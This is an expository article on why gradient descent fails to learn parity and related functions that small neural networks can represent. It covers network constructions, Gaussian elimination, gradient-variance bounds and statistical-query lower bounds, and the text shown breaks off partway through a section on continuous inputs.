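# Functions that neural networks can represent but gradient descent fails to learn

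## What does it mean to represent a function but fail to learn it?

A neural network represents a function if some setting of its internal numbers makes it compute that function. It learns the function if a training procedure that starts from random numbers arrives at such a setting. A network can be able to represent a function that training fails to find. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a hidden group of input bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A network with a few dozen units can compute a parity of 30 bits without error, and a few dozen labelled examples are enough to identify the hidden group. Yet gradient descent, the usual training method, makes no progress once the group is moderately large. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, treat this as a test for any theory of why deep learning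 works, because a theory that applied to every function alike would wrongly predict that gradient descent learns parity.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A feedforward network is a function with adjustable parameters. In its simplest form it takes an input x of n numbers and passes them to a single layer of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

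f(x) = a₁ σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ σ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

The number of hidden units, m, is the width of the network. The most common activation is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without an activation, the expression would reduce to a single linear formula, however many units it had. From here on, "weights" includes the biases.

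Each training example pairs an input x with a label y, and the target function is the unknown function that produces the labels. A loss measures how far the network's output f(x) is from the label, for instance half the squared difference, ½(y − f(x))². The training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and the population loss is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. A wide enough network can memorise its training examples and bring the training loss to zero while its population loss stays no lower than guessing would give.

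Gradient descent (GD) lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. GD moves all the weights a short way in the direction of steepest decrease, recomputes the gradient, and repeats:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. GD averages the gradient over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages it over a small random batch at each step, which is cheaper and noisier. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backward through the network from the error at the output.

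A trained network is useful only if several things go right together. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists three: the network must contain a good predictor, training must find it, and the predictor must hold up on unseen data. The last of these depends in turn on whether the data are enough to single out the target function at all. So there are three questions to keep apart:

- Do good weights exist?
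- Do the examples contain enough information to pick out the target?
- Does the training procedure find the weights?

The universal approximation theorem gives a general answer to the first question. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, provided it has enough units and its activation is not a polynomial. As Zhao points out, the theorem gives no bound on the size of the network and no method for finding its weights. Parity is a good test case because one can answer the first two questions exactly, with small numbers, and the answer to both is yes.

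### A small network that computes parity

Let each of the n input bits be +1 or −1, and let S be a hidden subset of k of them. The parity on S is the product of the bits in S, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1 and +1 otherwise. If we write −1 as 1 and +1 as 0, computing the parity means determining whether the number of ones in S is odd, which is the question from the opening. Flipping any bit in S flips the parity, and the bits outside S don't affect it.

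The label depends on S only through a count, the number s of ones in it, and that makes the network easy to build. Take three bits. The expression

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

gives 0, 1, 0, 1 as s runs from 0 to 3:

| s | ReLU(s) | −2 ReLU(s − 1) | +2 ReLU(s − 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

Each term stays at zero until the count reaches a certain value and then rises in a straight line. The first term makes the sum rise, the second makes it fall after s = 1, and the third makes it rise again after s = 2. Each extra bit in the subset lengthens the zigzag and requires one more unit, so k units produce the 0/1 answer for any k. Doubling the zigzag and subtracting it from 1 gives the ±1 version. One more unit, with zero input weights and a bias of 1, can supply the constant 1, bringing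 the total to k + 1.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, also prove, with slightly different weights, that k + 1 ReLU units can express any parity on k bits exactly. Their weights are of moderate size, since the square root of the sum of their squares is at most 6k^(3/2). Liang and Lin (2022), in *Lower Bounds in Statistical Query model*, use three ReLUs for each possible value of the count to make a spike that equals 1 at that value and 0 at every other whole number, then add the spikes with alternating signs. This takes at most 3(k + 1) units, which is more than parity needs, but the same construction can represent any function of the count. A single unit with a cosine activation computes parity on any number of bits, as *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) notes, because cos(πs) alternates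 between +1 and −1 as the count s goes up.

In the ReLU network, every unit that takes part in the zigzag computes the count s by putting a weight of −½ on each bit in the secret set S and zero on all the others. The output weights and the biases depend only on k. Someone who knows S can therefore write the network down at once. For n = 30 and k = 15, it has 16 hidden units and about 500 weights, and its population loss is exactly zero.

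In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron, an early network with one layer of threshold units feeding a single output, can compute parity only if at least one of those units receives every input bit. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used backpropagation to train networks on parities of two to eight bits. One four-bit network reached a solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, and its hidden units in effect counted the zeros.

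Parity gets harder for gradient descent to learn as the number of bits grows. *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* reports that gradient descent reliably solves the eight-bit case with 32 hidden units. At around 30 bits, however, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) found in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that it did no better than guessing.

### Recovering the hidden subset from examples

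There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, over a billion for n = 30, but slightly more than n examples are enough to tell them apart. A lack of data therefore doesn't explain the failure to learn.

Two different parities differ on exactly half of all inputs, so a random example has an even chance of ruling out any particular wrong subset. The probability that m independent examples all fail to rule it out is 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them is consistent with n + 10 such examples is below 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. When n = 30, this takes 40 examples.

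Finding the surviving subset does not require going through the billion candidates either. Zhao sets out the standard method. Write each input bit as zᵢ, equal to 1 if xᵢ = −1 and 0 if xᵢ = +1, and write the label as b in the same way. Let cᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. The label is then the sum of the bits in S in two-valued arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0:

c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + cₙzₙ = b

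Each example gives one linear equation in which the z's and b are known and the c's are unknown. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to eliminate the unknowns one by one, solves the system in roughly n³ elementary steps, or about 27,000 for n = 30.

Here is a case small enough to do by hand. There are three input bits and an unknown S, and three examples arrive:

| Input x | Label y | Input as z | b | Equation |
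|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
| (+1, −1, −1) | −1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | +1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the third cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1. So S consists of the first and third bits, and the target is x₁x₃. The three examples therefore determine the labels of the other five possible inputs.

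Gaussian elimination needs correct labels, because one wrong label corrupts every equation that the method combines with it. With correct labels, it can learn a parity from few examples and with little computing time. So when gradient descent fails to learn a parity, the cause is neither a network too small to represent it nor a lack of information in the data.

### Why failure concerns a class of functions

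Gradient descent can learn the parity of bits 2, 5 and 9 if the network starts at weights that compute it. The loss is then zero before training begins, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. Shoshani and Shamir make the same point about algorithms in general, since a procedure can "learn" any fixed function by ignoring the data and returning that function.

For this reason a claim of failure usually concerns a whole class of functions, such as all the parities on n bits. The designer chooses the network, the starting weights and the step size before someone picks the target from the class, either at random or to make the method fail. The typical theorem is that every method of a certain kind does badly on some parity, or on most of them. Which parities are hard depends on the method, since no single parity makes every method fail.

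Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to the random choice of S. They say the problem is not hard when S is known in advance. For example, a suitable recurrent network (one that reads its input a piece at a time) can learn the parity of all n bits. Shoshani and Shamir are less satisfied with this explanation, because in practice standard networks also fail on the full parity, which involves no random choice. The two positions are compatible, since knowing the target helps a designer who builds that knowledge into the network, but not an ordinary network with ordinary random starting weights. A proof of failure for one fixed function must then specify the network, the starting weights and the training method, and it applies only to those.

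### Local and global search

Training is a search through the space of possible weights, and a search can be local or global. A local search repeatedly moves from its current solution to a slightly better one nearby, until it finds no improvement or runs out of time. A global search returns the best solution in the whole space.

Gradient descent is a local search. The gradient at a point depends only on the loss in the immediate neighbourhood of that point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count this reliance on local properties to reach a global objective among the main deficiencies of deep learning. Local information is sometimes enough. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that in a linear network without hidden units, the squared error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, so small steps downhill reach it from any start.

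With hidden units, the loss surface is no longer bowl-shaped, and the classic worry is that training will get stuck in a local minimum, a point lower than everything around it but higher than the best point elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that their method shares this weakness with every hill-climbing procedure, though in hundreds of runs on two-bit parity they got stuck in a local minimum only twice. A local search can also fail where the loss surface is flat. Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, a simplified class of models that can express parity, and prove that these models have no bad local minima under a condition on the size of the weights. For parity, they find saddle points, where the slope is zero but some path still leads down. Around a half-learned parity, a short move lowers the loss by at most roughly its length raised to a power that grows with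 n, which is almost nothing when the move is small and n is large.

A global search over parities tries all 2ⁿ subsets and keeps the one that agrees with every example. This takes about a billion trials at n = 30 and about 10³⁰ at n = 100, so the definition of a global search guarantees the quality of the answer but sets no limit on the running time. Gaussian elimination finds the same subset in far fewer steps, but only because the equations for a parity are linear, and most functions don't allow this shortcut.

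## Why does the gradient say almost nothing about a parity?

Current discussion of this failure goes back to an experiment that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. They chose the subset S by including each of the n input bits with probability one half, so k was usually close to n/2. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units on random inputs labelled with the parity on S. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, until at about n = 30 it stayed at chance. The network then had about 300 hidden units, far more than it needed to represent the parity.

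Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues traced the failure to the gradient. For any fixed weights, the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity produced the labels, so a method that only follows gradients gets almost no information about which parity to learn.

### How the target enters the gradient

Take the square loss, and write h(x) for the target function and f(x) for the network's output. E[…] stands for the average over all 2ⁿ inputs, so the population loss is ½E[(f(x) − h(x))²]. Let gⱼ(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to weight j, meaning how fast the output on input x changes when that weight moves. The slope of the loss in weight j is then

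∂L/∂θⱼ = E[f(x) gⱼ(x)] − E[h(x) gⱼ(x)]

The term E[f(x) gⱼ(x)] does not contain the target. It is the slope of ½E[f(x)²], so on its own it would make gradient descent shrink the output toward zero, the best constant guess when +1 and −1 are equally common. The target enters the gradient only through the other term, the correlation between h and gⱼ.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages to zero. If we treat each function as a vector with 2ⁿ entries, one per input, this means that the parities are at right angles to one another. There are 2ⁿ of them, as many as the vectors have entries, so together they span every direction. Pythagoras's theorem then gives, for every gⱼ,

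sum over all S of E[h_S(x) gⱼ(x)]² = E[gⱼ(x)²]

where h_S is the parity on S. Two bits are enough to see this at work. Suppose gⱼ(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 2 when both bits are +1 and 0 on the other three inputs. The four parities are the constant 1 (for the empty subset), x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Each has a correlation of 2/4 = ½ with gⱼ. The four squares add up to 1, which is also the average of gⱼ squared, (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4.

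The right-hand side depends only on the network, so the parities have to share a fixed total, and with 2ⁿ parities the average share is E[gⱼ(x)²]/2ⁿ. Let G² be the sum of E[gⱼ(x)²] over all the weights. Adding up the shares gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved:

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / (number of targets)

The variance here is the average squared distance between the gradient for a randomly chosen target and the mean gradient over all targets. The bound holds for any class of mutually uncorrelated functions whose average square is at most 1. It also holds for the hinge loss used in the experiment, because with labels of ±1 the gradient again splits into a part that does not depend on the label and a part proportional to it. The same argument applies to the second part.

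The architecture affects the bound only through G. A deeper or wider network can have a larger G, but G would have to grow exponentially with n to offset the 2ⁿ in the denominator. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) examines how far extra width can compensate for imprecise gradients, and finds that this depends on the diversity of the functions the units compute rather than the number of units.

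### How small the signal is

The square root of the variance is the typical size of the part of the gradient that depends on the target.

| n | Number of parities | Typical signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | G/32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | G/1,024 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | G/32,768 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | G/34 million |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | G/10¹⁵ |

Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so at n = 100 the signal is only a few times larger than the rounding error in a number of size G. Single precision keeps about seven digits and reaches that point when n is in the mid-forties. Because the variance is small, few parities can shift the gradient by much more than the typical amount. At n = 100, a shift of a thousand times that amount is still smaller than G/10¹², and at most one parity in a million produces a larger one.

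At n = 30, sampling noise is large enough to explain the failure. Rounding isn't, since ordinary arithmetic can easily register a signal of G/32,768. SGD estimates the correlations from a batch of B examples, and each example contributes a term of typical length G that is almost entirely noise. Averaging reduces the noise to about G/√B, so the batch must contain around 2³⁰ examples, or a billion, before the noise is as small as the signal. Spreading the examples over many small steps doesn't reduce the total needed while the weights stay roughly where they were. GD over all the data has no sampling noise, but each step must process all billion inputs. Either way, learning the parity takes about as much computation as trying every subset.

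The idea that uncorrelated targets are hard to learn predates this experiment. It comes from the theory of statistical queries, which covers learning algorithms that receive only approximate averages over the data.

### Periodic functions of a weighted sum

Parity alternates as the number of ones increases, so it is a periodic function of that number. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) proved that the gradient carries equally little information about many periodic functions of real-valued inputs. These targets have the form ψ(v·x), where ψ is a fixed periodic function and v is an unknown weight vector. The larger the norm of v, the more often the target oscillates over the range of typical inputs. When ψ is a zigzag, a network with one hidden ReLU layer can compute the target exactly on any bounded region, by the same construction as for parity.

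Suppose the inputs come from a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian, and the direction of v is random. The variance of the gradient across targets is then at most the sum of a term that shrinks exponentially with n and a term that shrinks exponentially with the length of v. This follows from Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves. The target consists of waves at v and its multiples. For any fixed function of the network, the total squared amplitude over all possible waves is limited, and when v is random, very little of it is likely to lie where the target's waves are. As with parities, the bound makes almost no assumption about the network.

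In one of Shamir's examples, one can write the whole loss surface down. The target is cos(2π v·x), the model is cos(2π w·x) with adjustable weights w, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. Unless w or v is close to zero, the average squared error is almost exactly

L(w) ≈ 1 − exp(−2π²‖w − v‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w + v‖²)

where ‖w − v‖ is the distance between w and v. The loss is zero at w = v and at w = −v, which give the same function. At a distance of ½ from the nearer of these solutions, the loss is 0.7% below the plateau value of 1. At a distance of 1, it is about three billionths below, and at a distance of 2 the difference is around 5 × 10⁻³⁵. In high dimensions a random starting point is almost certain to be far from both solutions. One could try to scale the tiny gradient up to a useful length, but Shamir points out that the scaling factor would be enormous, so the method would need the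 gradient to an unrealistic precision.

Gaussian elimination can learn parities where gradient descent fails. Periodic targets may have no such efficient alternative. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends their hardness from gradient methods to all polynomial-time algorithms, under cryptographic assumptions.

### Flatness without bad local minima

The cosine surface has only three points where the slope is exactly zero: a maximum at w = 0 and the two solutions. It has no bad local minima, but gradient descent still stalls because the surface is almost flat nearly everywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise concluded that neither local minima nor saddle points seemed to cause the failures in their experiments.

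The tree tensor networks that Furman and colleagues studied show the same combination in a model with many layers. Each network is a tree of small tables of weights. Each node receives a short vector from each branch below it, multiplies their entries together in all combinations, and passes weighted sums of the products upward. To compute a parity, the network represents each input bit as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and each node computes the exclusive-or (parity) of two bits. For n bits this takes n − 1 nodes with eight weights each.

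The theorem that rules out bad local minima covers every target the network can represent, including parity. It requires the weights to have minimum norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares among all settings that compute the same function. This condition is fairly mild, because training in infinitely small steps preserves it if it holds at the start. Even without it, some path leads from any imperfect setting of the weights to one with lower loss, and the loss never rises along the way. Furman and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

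The flat saddle point for the parity of all n bits lies where all the weights equal ½. Although Furman and colleagues call the parity half-learned there, the network gives (½, ½) for every input, which amounts to a constant guess. For small r, a move of length r away from this point lowers the loss by at most

C · r^(n/2 + 1)

where C does not depend on r. For n = 32 the exponent is 17, so shortening the move by a factor of ten reduces the possible gain by a factor of 10¹⁷.

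The exponent comes from the structure of the tree, which has n/2 bottom nodes that each read two bits. While a bottom node has equal weights, its output does not depend on its bits, and a function that does not depend on some bit has no correlation with the full parity. So the loss cannot fall until all n/2 bottom nodes change and the top node starts to favour one answer over the other. The network multiplies the effects of these changes, and a product of n/2 + 1 small numbers is extremely small.

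This result shows that a guarantee about local minima is no guarantee about training time. Furman and colleagues suggest, but do not establish, that saddles slow ordinary networks down. They do not prove that training passes near the saddle, and some ordinary nonlinear networks do have bad local minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a different emphasis, but a saddle of such high order is a flat region, so both groups describe a surface with hardly any slope. The variance bound is broader in that it applies to every network and every setting of the weights, but narrower in that it is an average over many targets, while the saddle belongs to one particular parity.

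### Why the average does not cover the full parity

An average over 2ⁿ parities doesn't rule out that one of them has a much larger share of the signal than the rest. The obvious candidate is the full parity, where S contains all n bits. If the class contains only that function, the bound on the variance is G².

Symmetry can help show that some fixed parities are hard to learn. An ordinary network with random starting weights treats all input positions alike, so its chance of learning a parity depends only on the size of S. If it fails on average over all subsets of size k, it fails on each of them. Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera used such symmetries in 2022 to prove hardness for fixed parities. But the argument needs many subsets of the same size. With n = 30, there are about 155 million subsets of size 15, but only 30 of size 29 and one of size 30.

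Shoshani and Shamir closed this gap in 2025 for a specific network and training method. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The loss is the linear loss −E[f(x) h(x)], which is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. Training is gradient descent with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added at every step, starting from Gaussian weights with the same standard deviation. They prove that after T steps the loss is, with high probability, still within

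exp(−k/18)

of zero. The probability that this fails is at most (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) · exp(−k/18), where η is the step size. Unless one of the settings is exponentially large in k, gradient descent therefore learns nothing useful about any parity of sufficient size, including the full one.

The proof starts with the gradient for a single hidden unit. A ReLU unit passes a gradient to its input weights only on inputs where it is active, so the gradient depends on how the parity correlates with the unit's on/off pattern. If the unit's weights are all equal and its bias is zero, the pattern is a majority vote of the bits, which has a noticeable correlation with the full parity, about 0.04 for n = 100. With Gaussian weights, the pattern is a weighted vote, and Shoshani and Shamir show that its average squared correlation with the parity is below 6·exp(−k/4). For k = 100, the typical correlation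 is therefore less than 0.00001.

Equal and unequal weights differ so much because inputs of opposite parity cancel less completely when the weights are equal. With equal weights, the vote depends only on the number of ones. The parity alternates as that number rises, and cutting the sequence off at the halfway point leaves a remainder. With unequal weights, inputs of both parities are mixed together on each side of the threshold and cancel almost completely.

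The gradient can be small on average and still be large in a few places, such as the majority vote itself, so the proof has to show that training is unlikely to reach them. Shoshani and Shamir compare the real training run with an altered one that replaces every gradient shorter than exp(−k/18) with zero. The added noise is much larger than the difference this makes, so the two runs are statistically almost indistinguishable. The altered run is a random walk until it reaches a place with a large gradient. Such places are so rare that it almost certainly does not reach one within T steps, and a random walk does not learn parity.

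The theorem requires k to be at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the number of units, inputs and steps. With σ = 1, 2,000 inputs, 2,001 hidden units and 50,000 steps, the minimum k is about 1,990 bits. The theorem therefore covers the full parity of 2,000 bits, for which exp(−k/18) is below 10⁻⁴⁸, but not the parities of 30 to 50 bits that gradient descent already fails to learn in experiments. It supports the exponential trend, but its constants are probably far from tight.

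### Starting weights of +1 and −1

The starting weights matter for the full parity, because a unit whose weights are all +1 or −1 computes the majority of the input bits after flipping some of them. Flipping bits changes the full parity by at most a sign, so every such unit starts out noticeably correlated with the full parity, while units with Gaussian weights almost never do.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that one step of full gradient descent can learn the parity of all n input bits. If the hidden weights start at random values of ±1 and training adjusts only the output weights under the linear loss, the resulting network classifies every input correctly. The proof requires on the order of n⁴ hidden units, or n² if the activation levels off at a fixed value. The method also works for parities that omit only a few bits. With Gaussian starting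 weights, however, noisy gradient descent on the same loss stays exponentially close to chance for any parity of at least n/2 bits, unless the width or the number of steps is exponential in n.

This success depends closely on the starting weights. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 bits, using SGD and the hinge loss. When they added Gaussian noise to the ±1 starting weights, accuracy fell as the noise grew. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 still allowed some learning at 50 bits, but not with more bits. Drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or setting some of them to zero, prevented learning. Starting weights of ±1 also don't help a network learn the parity of a random subset of about half the bits, because the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues holds for any weights.

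It is still partly open whether similar proofs hold for the square loss and for SGD. For the square loss, Shoshani and Shamir have a result only for a single ReLU unit. When k is even and at least 4, such a unit can bring the loss from 1 down to 1 − 1/(8k²), up to a choice of sign, but under noisy gradient descent the loss stays exponentially close to 1. With more units, the square loss makes them interact, and the weights may no longer behave like a random walk. SGD is harder to analyse because its noise depends on the current weights. Some contrived networks do learn parities by SGD, so a general theorem would have to exclude them. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that learning parities is hard for an extremely broad class of the remaining architectures.

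## What do statistical-query lower bounds prove?

The variance bound limits the information in a single gradient. A limit on a whole training run has to cover all the information the algorithm receives about the data. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) introduced a model that accounts for all of this information and proved that parities are hard to learn in that model.

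### The statistical-query oracle

In Kearns's model, the learner sends queries to an oracle, an imaginary device with access to the data, and never sees an example itself. Each query consists of a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and +1. The oracle may return any number within τ of the true average E[q(x, h(x))], where h is the target function. For example, the query x₁y measures how strongly the first bit correlates with the label. The true average is 1 if the target is the parity on S = {1} and 0 if it is any other parity. When the true average is 0 and τ = 0.01, the oracle may return anything from −0.01 to 0.01.

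Someone with real examples can simulate the oracle by averaging q over a sample. With B examples, the average has an error of about 1/√B, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires on the order of 10,000 examples. Keeping all of a million answers within 0.01 with 99% probability takes about 380,000 fresh examples per query.

Kearns introduced statistical queries to learn from data with wrong labels. If random errors flip a fraction η of the labels, the correlation of any function with the label is multiplied by 1 − 2η, and a learner that uses only averages can correct for that. Statistical queries sufficed for almost every class of functions that researchers then knew how to learn efficiently. Parity was the notable exception, because the algorithm for learning it, Gaussian elimination, relies on individual examples.

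Gradient descent fits the model well. For a loss ℓ(f(x), y), the slope in weight j is

E[ℓ′(f(x), y) gⱼ(x)]

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and gⱼ is again the derivative of the output with respect to the weight. This is the average of a function of x and y, so one query per weight yields the whole gradient, once the values are rescaled to lie between −1 and +1. Training a network with p weights for T steps takes pT queries. To account for batches, *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) matches the tolerance to the sampling error of a batch, although that error is random and the oracle's may be chosen by an adversary. The model puts no limit on what the learner does between queries, so momentum, adaptive step sizes and changes to the architecture during training are all allowed.

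### The proof for parities

When labels are ±1, every query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part proportional to it:

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + y · ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]

When labels are ±1, a query q(x, y) is the sum of a label-free part, ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)], and g(x)·y, where g(x) = ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]. For a fixed input distribution, the label-free part has the same average for every target, so the query can reveal nothing about the target except the correlation between the label and g(x). Reyzin (2020), in the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, credits this observation to Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman. A query of the form g(x)·y is called a correlational statistical query (CSQ).

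As with the gradient, the squared correlations of g with all 2ⁿ parities add up to E[g(x)²], which is at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with g whose absolute value is greater than τ.

Now suppose that the oracle answers 0 to every correlational query. This is a correct answer for all parities except those 1/τ² at most, so Q queries rule out no more than Q/τ² parities. At the end the learner has to output some classifier, and this too has a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. If (Q + 1)/τ² is less than 2ⁿ, some parity agrees with every answer the learner received and is still almost uncorrelated with its output. A learner that is to beat correlation τ on every parity therefore needs

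Q ≥ τ² · 2ⁿ − 1

queries. A correlation of 0.01 corresponds to an accuracy of 50.5%, so the bound applies even to learners that barely improve on guessing.

| Tolerance τ | Examples per query | Queries needed, n = 30 | n = 60 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 100 | 11 million | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 107,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 0.001 | about 1 million | 1,070 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

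In every row, the number of queries times the number of examples per query is about 2ⁿ. More precise answers reduce the number of queries but not the total work.

At n = 30 the bound covers only a short training run. The network that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained at that size had about 9,600 weights, so each gradient step takes about 9,600 queries, and at τ = 0.01 a dozen steps exceed the bound. One could not have predicted their result from the theorem alone. At n = 60 the same design has about 37,000 weights, and the bound would apply for three billion training steps.

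Kearns's original proof instead draws the parity at random and shows that the true answer to any yes-or-no query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² across parities, so the oracle can nearly always return the mean. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues later applied the same calculation to gradients. The calculation also shows that hard parities are common. At n = 60 and τ = 0.01, a million queries rule out at most 10¹⁰ of the roughly 10¹⁸ parities, or about one in 100 million.

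The proof has to limit both the number of queries and their precision. A learner with unlimited queries could test each subset in turn. If precision were unlimited, a single query would be enough. The learner could multiply each parity by a different small number and add up the results, and the correlation of this sum with the label would identify the target parity.

### SQ dimension

In 1994, after a first conference version of Kearns's paper, Blum, Furst and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary classes in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*. The SQ dimension of a class, for a given distribution of inputs, is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in size. In the form that Reyzin gives, a learner whose tolerance is never finer than τ needs at least

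(dτ² − 1)/2

queries to reach a correlation of τ. The parities on n bits are all uncorrelated, so d = 2ⁿ, and the formula gives half the number derived above.

The SQ dimension also gives an upper bound, because any class with a small SQ dimension can be weakly learned from few queries. If the dimension is d, a learner can take d functions that realise it and query the correlation of each with the label. At least one correlation must be about 1/d or more, since otherwise the target would be another nearly uncorrelated function and the dimension would be larger than d.

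Weak learning can be easy where accurate learning is hard. Reyzin gives the example of functions that are true whenever the first bit is 1 and otherwise equal some parity. Any two of them have a correlation of about ½, so the SQ dimension is tiny. Always answering "true" is right about 75% of the time, but improving on that requires learning a parity. Researchers have defined a strong SQ dimension for such cases, and here it is 2ⁿ.

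When a more ordinary class of functions has a large SQ dimension, it is often because the class contains many parities. A decision tree, which classifies an input by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, can compute the parity of 10 bits with 1,023 tests. Choosing the 10 bits from 1,024 gives about 3 × 10²³ uncorrelated functions, each with a fairly small tree. Blum and colleagues concluded that no statistical-query algorithm can even weakly learn decision trees in polynomial time on uniformly random inputs. The result applies to ID3, a well-known method for growing such trees from data.

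### Every algorithm fails on some target

Like the variance bound, these theorems concern a class of targets. If a class is hard enough, every algorithm that makes at most Q queries with tolerance τ fails to learn some target in it, and that target may depend on the algorithm. The theorems do not show that the full parity alone is hard to learn, because a class with one member has an SQ dimension of 1.

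A class of functions is at least as hard to learn as any subset of it. Furman and colleagues use this to show that ReLU networks of width proportional to n are hard to learn from statistical queries, since such networks can compute every parity. The result does not show that a typical network of that size is hard to learn. The decision-tree theorem has the same limit, because it depends on trees that compute parities, and trees grown from medical or financial records may be very different.

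In other respects the theorems are general. They hold for any network the learner trains, including one far larger than the target. They also require no unproven assumptions about computational complexity, because the learner fails for lack of information about the target rather than computing time.

### Why square loss leads to correlational queries

The square-loss gradient depends on the label only through the correlation E[h(x) gⱼ(x)], so gradient descent with this loss needs only correlational queries. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) gives these queries for a ReLU network. The query for the weight from input i to a hidden unit is, up to a constant, the correlation of the label with xᵢ, counting only inputs on which the unit is active.

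If the labels are ±1 and the learner knows the input distribution, this is no real restriction, because every other query splits as shown above. If the labels are real numbers, a general query can also ask about a nonlinear function of the label, such as its square, and that can make a great difference. Take a target that multiplies k out of n independent Gaussian inputs. These products are uncorrelated with one another, just like parities, so correlational queries have a hard time. But the average of

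y²(xᵢ² − 1)

is 2 if input i belongs to the product and 0 if it does not. As long as k is small, n such queries find all the relevant inputs. With inputs of ±1 the trick fails, because y² is always 1.

A large family of uncorrelated real-valued functions gives a lower bound for correlational queries but not for general statistical queries. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, citing algorithms that use general statistical queries to learn certain uncorrelated polynomials efficiently.

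Square loss doesn't guarantee that training stays within the correlational model. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) considers a single unit that takes two gradient steps on the same example. The first step moves the weights by an amount proportional to the label. In the second step, the unit's input on that example depends on the label, so the activation's derivative is a nonlinear function of the label. A bound for correlational queries therefore covers training in which each step uses fresh data, but not necessarily training that reuses data.

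### Small networks on smooth inputs

The inputs so far have been bits, but the hardness does not depend on their being discrete. Three groups found hard targets among small networks with one hidden layer and continuous inputs.

*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) keeps the hidden subset S but replaces the count of ones with a sum of real numbers. The targets are φ(sum of xᵢ over i in S), where φ is a smooth wave built from sigmoid units, which switch gradually from 0 to 1. As the sum increases, units that switch on alternate with units that switch off, so the network is a rounded version of the zigzag that computes parity. If two subsets differ in many places, knowing the sum over their common inputs hardly helps to predict either wave, so the two targets are almost uncorrelated.

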